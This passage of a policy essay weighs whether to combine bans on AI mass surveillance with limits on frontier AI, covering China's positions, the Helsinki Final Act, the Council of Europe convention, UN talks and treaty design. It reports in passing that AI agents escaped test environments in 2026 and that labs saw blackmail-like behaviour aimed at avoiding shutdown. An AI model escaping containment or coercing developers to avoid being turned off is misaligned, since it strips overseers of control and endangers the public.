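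The change between Sanders's two bills gives the distraction argument some support. His March bill made protecting privacy and civil rights a condition for resuming construction. In September, after AI agents had escaped over the summer, he proposed a ban aimed at loss of control. But the March bill only called for a later law to protect those rights, so the September bill removed no existing protection. Sanders could also pursue both bills at once.

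Other members of Congress took up some of the demands about users. A draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a duty of care for chatbot developers and reports on AI's effects on jobs. Before the coalition existed, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, had already listed civil liberties among the things AI puts at risk.

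### What the coalition gained

The coalition has achieved little in Congress so far on either agenda. Cappelletti thought the superintelligence bill unlikely to pass under a Republican majority, and the supporters he names are AI company employees, not unions or churches. Bannon's signature on the declaration did not make the bill bipartisan. He and Sanders attended the same AI conference in September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that both oppose data centres. Such contacts may make it easier for a Republican to support limits later, but the conference came after Sanders announced his bill.

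The institute did more about present harms outside Congress. Five days after publishing the declaration, it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies, on the orders of Governor Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions. It also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. A safety group was thus using staff time to protect current users, not just signing statements. But this work concerns families and chatbots, so it doesn't help campaigners against police cameras.

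Casar has since moved towards a narrower ban on frontier AI. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on this subject would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

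When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A new bill would have to specify how much human involvement makes AI-assisted research acceptable, a problem a commenter had also raised about the Global Call. It would also enact only part of one of the declaration's 33 principles. In the institute's poll, 76% agreed with that principle, but the principle also covered self-replication, resistance to shutdown and weapons of mass destruction, so the poll did not measure support for a ban on self-improvement alone.

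## Surveillance bans and the prospect of agreement with China

A worldwide limit on frontier AI would need China's agreement, because the leading Chinese developers are only months behind the American ones. China's police are also among the world's biggest users of face recognition. If campaigners put frontier limits and a ban on mass surveillance into the same text, the Chinese government may refuse to sign any of it. It may also treat the whole project as an attack on its form of government, and Chinese officials who fear losing control of AI would then find it risky to argue for the frontier limits at home.

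Nobody prominent seems to have published this objection to bundling in full. Participants at the Athens Roundtable came close when they said geopolitics limits the reach of red lines based on human rights. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* start from a similar premise when they describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", although they also list mass surveillance among their examples. Campaigners who want rights groups to sign have little reason to make the argument publicly, so it may be more common in private.

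### The sentence China accepted at UNESCO

China has already accepted one text against AI surveillance, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, voted for it in November 2021, including China, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021). One sentence in it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This was the first time China had endorsed an international organisation's principles against AI mass surveillance, according to *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), a summary of a Politico article by the software company Monitaur.

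So China does accept some texts that mention surveillance, but this one required very little of it. Governments apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis" and in line with the "governing structures of each State", and nobody can inspect or punish them. The UNESCO official who presented the ban named no country, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the members included several countries known to use AI for such surveillance, and each could assume that the ban was about other countries.

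The term "mass surveillance" is also open to dispute. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect the same month, allows face-recognition cameras in public places where public security requires them. A Chinese official can therefore call the cameras lawful policing, much as a British official might defend live face recognition in London. The vote does not seem to have changed Chinese practice much. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who had criticised face recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019, later warned that big-data surveillance and a planned national internet ID would greatly expand state control. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, describes her as one of the few prominent people in China to have challenged AI surveillance.

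### Chinese names on the Global Call

Several well-known Chinese scientists signed the Global Call, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, also signed. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Zeng's institute joined as organisations.

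These signatures are weaker evidence than they look. The Call refers to human rights only in general terms. Surveillance appears only among the examples on its website, where the organisers warn that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The signatories also include Taiwan AI Labs and Audrey Tang, who is listed as Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador. The Chinese government claims Taiwan as its territory and would almost certainly refuse to sign alongside them, so a professor's signature is poor evidence that the government would sign.

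The signatures are still some evidence of what Chinese officials will accept, because China censors debate about AI. Professors at a leading state university and an institute in Beijing would probably have avoided the Call if they had expected officials to see a general reference to human rights as hostile.

### Texts that left surveillance out

If surveillance bans are an obstacle to agreement with China, texts without them should have got further there. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on the red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The list includes deception and cyberattacks but not surveillance, though IDAIS called it "non-exhaustive". On the second day, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes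 from FAR.AI, a safety group involved in the dialogues, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the British summit in November 2023. The declaration is mostly about the dangers of frontier models. It has no clause on surveillance, but the governments recognised a need to address human rights, privacy and data protection. A year later, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

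| Text | Who took part from China | Surveillance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Government | Ruled out in one sentence | Voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Government | Absent, but human rights and privacy mentioned | Political statement without prohibitions |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Scientists | Absent | None |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | President | Absent | Political commitment |
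| Global Call, 2025 | Scientists, institutes and a company | Only among the website's examples | None |
| Talks with the United States, 2026 | President | Absent | Dialogue and an incident channel |

None of these is a binding limit on frontier AI, so leaving surveillance out has not been enough to get one. They also don't show that the omission was necessary. No published draft contains a surveillance clause that negotiators later removed to satisfy China, and the subject may never have come up at meetings about nuclear weapons or runaway AI.

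The nuclear statement is also a use ban, since it restricts what governments do with AI rather than what developers may build. China therefore has no general objection to use bans. It accepted one that protects it from a mistake by its rival and doesn't reduce its power at home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls the agreement sensible but not a template for harder agreements on AI safety.

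### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). When they met again in Washington in September, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, while Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which together form one of the eight results listed in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The list mentions neither surveillance nor human rights.

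Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports only Xi's appeal for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

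The two governments have come closest to agreement on human control of AI, but human control does not prevent surveillance. For example, a police chief who orders an AI system to follow every dissident in a city has complete control over it. Safety groups want people to be able to stop an AI system, while rights groups also care about who controls it and what they use it for.

### What China proposes itself

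China's own proposals offer the best support for the objection to bundling. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to stay under human control and for more testing and risk assessment. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or social systems. It opposes the *illegal* collection of personal information, so surveillance that Chinese law permits is consistent with it. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the general principle explicit, saying that "respect" between China and the United States included respect for each country's choice of social system, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was describing relations as a whole, but a Chinese negotiator could easily apply the same principle to a surveillance clause.

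Yet China itself proposed, in its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security, that governments should not conduct mass surveillance of other states. This wording would restrict American intelligence agencies abroad but not Chinese police at home. The limit Anthropic defended against the Pentagon was almost the reverse, since it protected Americans but not foreigners. A clause banning both foreign and domestic surveillance would protect the most people, but each government would have its own reason to refuse it.

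Rights language alone need not prevent agreement with China. In March 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution in the UN General Assembly that asked states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. Like the UNESCO sentence, the resolution is not binding and leaves each government to judge its own systems. China is therefore more likely to object to a clause that lets outsiders decide what counts as forbidden surveillance inside its borders.

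### The Helsinki comparison

The Helsinki Final Act is the best-known case of a communist government accepting human-rights terms in a security agreement. The Soviet Union signed it on 1 August 1975 with the United States, Canada and 32 European states. The Act was not a treaty and had no court or penalties to enforce it. It set out ten principles for relations between states, including respect for human rights and freedom of thought. In a separate part on humanitarian cooperation, the signatories promised to make it easier for families to reunite and for information to cross borders.

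The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference since the 1950s, mainly to secure its position in eastern Europe. In return for the rights terms, all the signatories promised to treat Europe's borders as inviolable, although the text still allowed peaceful changes by agreement. The Soviet Union also got a principle against intervention in internal affairs and the prospect of more trade with the West. The signatories promised to respect each other's right to choose a political and social system, which is very close to Wang's definition of respect. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured his colleagues that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house.

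Citizens then began to hold their governments to the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record Soviet violations. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act against their government in Charter 77. American supporters founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch. Western diplomats raised individual cases at follow-up meetings over the next decade. But the Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp, and by 1982 arrests had forced the group to disband. The political scientist Daniel Thomas credits the Final Act with an important part in ending communist rule, while other scholars give more weight to economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

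Helsinki suggests that campaigners should put surveillance into the text of an agreement and let citizens use it later, but earlier in 1975 the Soviet Union had rejected a human-rights condition that a foreign government could enforce. That January, President Gerald Ford signed a law that made normal trade terms conditional on freedom to emigrate. The Soviet Union responded by cancelling its trade agreement with the United States, though a new cap on American credit also played a part. Seven months later, the same leaders signed the Final Act, whose rights principles no foreign government could enforce. On that evidence, China might well accept a surveillance clause in a declaration but refuse one in a treaty with inspectors and penalties.

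A limit on frontier AI training runs would need inspectors for as long as it lasted. At Helsinki, the main Soviet gain was acceptance of existing borders, so Western governments had nothing to inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union left human rights out of their nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s, which did need monitoring.

It is also hard to think of anything China wants as much as the Soviet Union wanted its borders accepted. The obvious offer is advanced chips, but American policy is moving away from selling them. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that few orders have come in. Selling China better chips in exchange for a promise on surveillance could also backfire, because its police could use them to analyse camera footage.

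Two further differences make a repeat of Helsinki unlikely. Orlov's group had time to publish its reports before the police acted against it, whereas a government with AI surveillance might identify the members before they first met. The Chinese Communist Party has also studied the Soviet collapse at length, so its negotiators are unlikely to share Gromyko's confidence that rights language is harmless.

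### When a text leaves surveillance out

Rights groups may worry, conversely, that if governments agree on a list of prohibited AI uses and surveillance isn't on it, officials may take the omission as approval. Existing human-rights law would still apply to surveillance, but the list would influence what regulators fund and what companies feel free to sell. For example, a supplier of face recognition could truthfully advertise that its product crosses none of the internationally agreed red lines.

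Surveillance is already missing from some of the most prominent appeals for cooperation on AI. On 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and highlighted three risks to peace: AI in warfare, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports the speech at length without mentioning surveillance, although the omission may partly reflect what a Chinese state agency chose to report.

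Negotiators could reduce this danger by adding a sentence stating that the agreement authorises nothing that human-rights law forbids. This would be weaker than a ban, so it would protect people less, but China could probably accept it more easily. Negotiators could also copy the UNESCO sentence word for word into a non-binding statement on frontier AI. If China refused words it had already accepted, that would be the first direct evidence for the objection to bundling. If China agreed, campaigners would know that the wording is not the obstacle, but not whether China would accept a binding version.

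### The other government that may refuse

The objection assumes that China is the obstacle and that the United States would sign if China did. In Shenzhen, however, Trump opposed global rules and Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Some of Trump's domestic allies on this issue want no binding commitments. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, supports talking to China but warns against drifting towards enforceable limits on American companies, which other countries could use to catch up.

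Campaigners also cannot assume that the United States would accept a surveillance ban. It was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, so it was not among the 193 governments that adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 but has since announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026. The Pentagon also spent much of this year in a dispute with a supplier that refused to let it use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

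The United States is not entirely closed to frontier limits. Segerie points out that Trump offered the UN an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons while rejecting "centralized global governance". The United States might therefore accept a narrow agreement on biological weapons, and China has similar reasons to want one. Adding a surveillance ban to that agreement could lead both countries to reject it, like the state in the earlier example that wants frontier limits but scores the package below zero.

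But if the United States refuses any enforceable limit on frontier AI, dropping the surveillance ban to please China gains the safety groups nothing and loses the rights groups a ban they wanted. Campaigners would do better to find out first whether both governments would sign a frontier limit on its own. Their next chance to judge is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year.

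## One treaty or several: the Council of Europe and the United Nations

A government may have to accept a surveillance ban to join a limit on frontier AI if negotiators put both in the same treaty. Governments have already written one treaty on AI and human rights, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which contains no bans. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and its ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

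### What the convention requires

A government that joins the convention must ensure that AI systems, from design to retirement, respect the human rights it has already promised to protect. The convention creates no new rights, as the Council of Europe (2024) explains in its official report. Governments must assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain when a system violates their rights, and maintain independent oversight bodies.

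Under the convention, public authorities, such as police forces, and the companies working for them must follow these rules. For all other companies, including frontier AI developers, a government may either apply the same rules or choose other measures, including voluntary ones.

Bans appear in one paragraph of Article 16, which requires each government to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because each government decides which uses those are and whether to ban them, one country could outlaw live face recognition while its neighbour allowed it with a judge's approval, and both would comply. The Council of Europe also wants governments to review their bans, so they can lift them if the risk falls.

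The closest thing to an official reason for having no common list is the assumption that governments "are best placed to make relevant regulatory choices" for their own circumstances. The ministers had also asked for a treaty of general principles "conducive to innovation". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies.

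The drafters took into account the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved two months earlier, but did not copy its list of eight banned practices. This is evidence against the precedent argument, since one list of use bans did not even lead to another. The omission made little difference to the EU, however, because its members can still apply EU law among themselves.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. If a city's police share their cameras with an intelligence agency, the convention applies when detectives use them to look for a burglar, but the government need not apply it when the agency uses them to look for spies. Other human-rights treaties still require the agency's surveillance to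 be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

The convention also exempts research until a system is available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. It therefore leaves out most of what a red line on building frontier models would cover. But a test from which AI agents can escape onto the internet could well interfere with people's rights, so after the incidents of summer 2026 a government could argue that the convention already applies to such tests.

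Safety groups would welcome the official report's idea that, when AI makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". The negotiators also drew on the Bletchley Declaration, although the Council of Europe does not connect it with this idea.

### Separate rooms in Geneva

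The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to any member state. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly had set up the Dialogue a year earlier for governments and others to exchange practices and develop common approaches, so the session was not a treaty negotiation.

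Safety and human rights had separate sessions on the second day. The UN human rights office and the World Bank led the human rights session, according to its chair's remarks in a transcript published by the United Nations. The UN's computing centre and its disaster-risk office ran the safety session, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Both sessions were scheduled at the same time, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so a delegation with one AI specialist had to choose between them. That probably affected many countries, since Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of those attending had never taken part in a discussion on AI before (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

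Rights groups themselves crossed this division. Global Partners Digital went to Geneva asking for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems designed to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. These are all bans on uses, but it also asked the UN's scientific panel on AI to gather evidence on high-risk capabilities. Three weeks after the Dialogue, five civil-society coalitions proposed a longer list in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The table compares the two lists with the six domains from the Global Call for AI Red Lines workshops.

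| Subject | Global Partners Digital | Five coalitions | Global Call's six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictive policing | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | No | No | Yes |
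| Loss of control | No | No | Yes |
| Children's safety | Not separately | Not separately | Yes |

The coalitions' list includes AI systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons threats. This is a frontier red line, and rights groups included it without a safety group having to bargain for it. They left out loss of control, although they described the list as illustrative.

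They want international human rights law to determine what is unacceptable. That law can be used to show why a model that helps people make a pathogen threatens the right to life, but not to decide how much help is too much. The UN human rights office and two of the coalitions organised a meeting in Geneva on putting red lines into practice. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, participants said the lines must draw on the knowledge of affected communities. People whom the police have wrongly stopped can say a great deal about where to draw a line on face recognition, but a line on help with pathogens will depend much more on virologists.

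### What the co-chairs found

Guterres told the Dialogue that the priorities should be safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The five coalitions then asked the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, to call for prohibitions or moratoria in their summary.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified: AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks; the need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills; respect for human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions red lines, which shows that the co-chairs did not see them as a point of agreement. Participants may still have raised them in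 the main discussions, which the full summary also covers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

### Türk's speech and the Bridgetown summit

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, combined the two agendas in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He warned that AI could become an "existential risk to humanity", the kind of language many rights groups had criticised in 2023. He also said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Global Issues, *AI*, 2026). That standard has the form of a frontier red line. AI systems had already escaped that summer, and more than one laboratory had reported behaviour resembling blackmail (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

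Türk also objected that a "handful of men" held almost unlimited power over AI, which is closer to the rights groups' usual complaint. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. A frontier agreement would need those countries, but a surveillance ban would also have to bind governments that only buy the technology.

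By then AI had become a routine subject at the UN. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called for talks on an "AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency; independent evaluation of advanced models; and help for countries to implement these measures.

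Nothing on that list is a prohibition, though Guterres separately repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. The deadline is also weak, because the call issued at Bridgetown asked governments to "begin discussions", as allAfrica reports, while Guterres himself urged them to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the target. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about halfway through the one-year period.

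### Three ways to arrange the bans

Governments that wanted both kinds of ban could put them in one treaty or negotiate unrelated treaties. They could also agree on a framework convention, which sets out general principles and institutions, and then add protocols, further agreements that each government joins separately.

| | One treaty with both lists | Framework with protocols | Separate treaties |
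|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | States needed for the frontier limits must also accept the use bans | Each protocol sets its own condition | Each treaty sets its own condition |
| How a breach comes to light | One body handles both complaints and technical inspections | Shared reporting, with separate inspectors | Separate bodies |
| Speed of amendment | Slow, unless technical limits have their own procedure | Can differ between protocols | Can differ between treaties |
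| Who enforces it | National authorities and international inspectors, with penalties that can cover both lists | The same bodies, protocol by protocol | Courts and regulators for use bans, inspectors for frontier limits |

The best-known success of the framework design is the pair of treaties that protect the ozone layer. Governments agreed on general duties in the 1985 Vienna Convention and on limits for particular chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. A less familiar example is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which.

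Suppose a framework convention on AI had separate protocols on surveillance, manipulation, help with weapons, and loss of control, and required members to accept any two. China could accept the protocols on weapons and loss of control and avoid the one on surveillance, which it would probably refuse. If members had to accept one use ban (surveillance or manipulation) and one frontier limit (weapons or loss of control), China could still avoid the surveillance protocol by accepting those on manipulation and weapons. If members had to accept all four, the convention would work like a single treaty. The entry rule therefore matters more than whether the convention is called a framework.

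The Council of Europe's convention could serve as a framework for use bans, because governments that wanted a common list could write it into an additional protocol that would bind only those that joined. The convention would be poorly suited to frontier limits. It exempts defence, in wording taken from the organisation's founding statute, and much of the research that such limits would restrict. Among non-European states, the organisation also opened the negotiations only to those "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe", a description that China is unlikely to meet.

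### Courts for people, inspectors for chips

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police arrested him a week later, and he argued that they had traced him with face recognition. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of it, so he could not prove this directly. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against Council of Europe members, accepted his account because nothing else explained how police had identified him so quickly. It ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

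The case shows why courts are suited to enforcing bans on particular uses of AI, and how they can fail. Glukhin knew something had happened to him, had a reason to complain, and could receive compensation. But the ruling took almost four years, and by then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia, which no longer carried out the court's judgments. A surveillance treaty could make such cases easier to win by requiring police to log every search and show the log to a regulator. Most people identified by a camera are never arrested, so they have no reason to suspect anything unless someone else checks.

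A limit on frontier AI must be enforced before anyone files a complaint, because no court can recover a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement on superintelligence therefore limits the computation used in training, which inspectors can check by tracking chips. A treaty that also restricted the release of models would require testing them after training.

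The two kinds of ban also need different inspectors. Under the Council of Europe's convention, each country's own oversight bodies monitor its compliance. This can work for surveillance, because the country's residents, journalists and courts have reason to expose a breach. It would not work between the United States and China, since neither would accept the other's regulator's assurance that a secret laboratory had stopped training. They would need international inspectors or some technical means of checking each other's chips.

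One organisation could employ both kinds of specialist, and they would sometimes help each other. Model testers could measure whether a chatbot manipulates people, and a court could protect an engineer who reported an illegal training run. But their skills overlap so little that a single treaty would not save much money on enforcement.

### Limits that must change quickly and bans that should not

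A limit on computation becomes less effective as developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after two years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10^24.

Under the Council of Europe's convention, an amendment takes effect only when every member has accepted it. If 60 governments decided independently and each had a 98% chance of accepting a change within a year, the chance that all would accept it in that time would be about 30%. With ten governments, it would be about 82%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a treaty with wide membership should not require unanimity to change a technical limit.

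The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem for chemicals it already covers. If its members cannot reach consensus on tightening a limit, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, and the change normally takes effect six months after members are notified. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment that governments must ratify, and the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons took a little over two years to enter into force. At the rate of progress assumed above, developers could get about 1.7 times as much from the same computation after a six-month delay, and about eleven times as much after a delay as long as the hydrofluorocarbon amendment's.

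Rights groups should want use bans to be slow to amend. A ban on identifying everyone at a protest will mean much the same in ten years, whatever software the police use. A procedure that let two thirds of governments change the wording quickly would also let them weaken it quickly, perhaps after a terrorist attack. Safety groups should want a procedure that makes red lines quick to tighten and slow to loosen. A single treaty could contain both procedures, but its drafters would have to separate the use bans from the red lines so completely that it would almost be two treaties.

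### Membership and penalties

A frontier AI agreement would benefit from including the countries that make advanced chips and chip-making equipment, in addition to the United States and China. A treaty banning certain AI uses can begin with any group of willing governments. Even a broad group of democracies may agree only on principles, as they did in the Council of Europe's convention, so a treaty that lists banned uses might start with fewer members than the convention has signatories.

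Two proposals from Bridgetown would allow some enforcement without the largest powers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI security, before they can sell in a market. The Montreal Protocol created a similar incentive by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined.

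Such conditions can protect buyers and put pressure on developers that need foreign customers, but they cannot stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model for itself or its government. They also do little to restrain a police force that buys cameras from a domestic supplier.

The best argument for a single treaty is that it could punish rights abuses more heavily. If a government broke the surveillance ban, the other members could cut off its supply of advanced chips, a much heavier penalty than a critical report from a human-rights committee and one that rights groups have rarely had available. But a government facing that penalty might leave the treaty, and its laboratories would no longer be inspected. Members that feared losing the inspections would probably overlook the surveillance, so the threat would be weakest against the countries with the most advanced AI.

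A framework with protocols that governments can accept separately avoids this problem, and it lets the two kinds of ban share scientific advice and reports. Its main drawback is that it can be slow. Ozone negotiators went from a framework to a protocol with limits in two years, but climate negotiators agreed on a framework in 1992 and a protocol with binding targets in 1997, which entered into force in 2005. If dangerous models may arrive within a few years, the United States and China should not wait for 163 delegations to settle general principles. They could sign a narrow agreement on frontier AI first and make it a protocol to the framework later.

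That order would be risky for rights groups, because talks between two rivals about chips and weapons would probably be held in private. The Council of Europe admitted 68 representatives of civil society and industry to its negotiations as observers. Rights groups could reasonably ask for a similar role in talks on frontier AI, at least when negotiators decide what inspectors may learn about the people whose data passes through a data centre.
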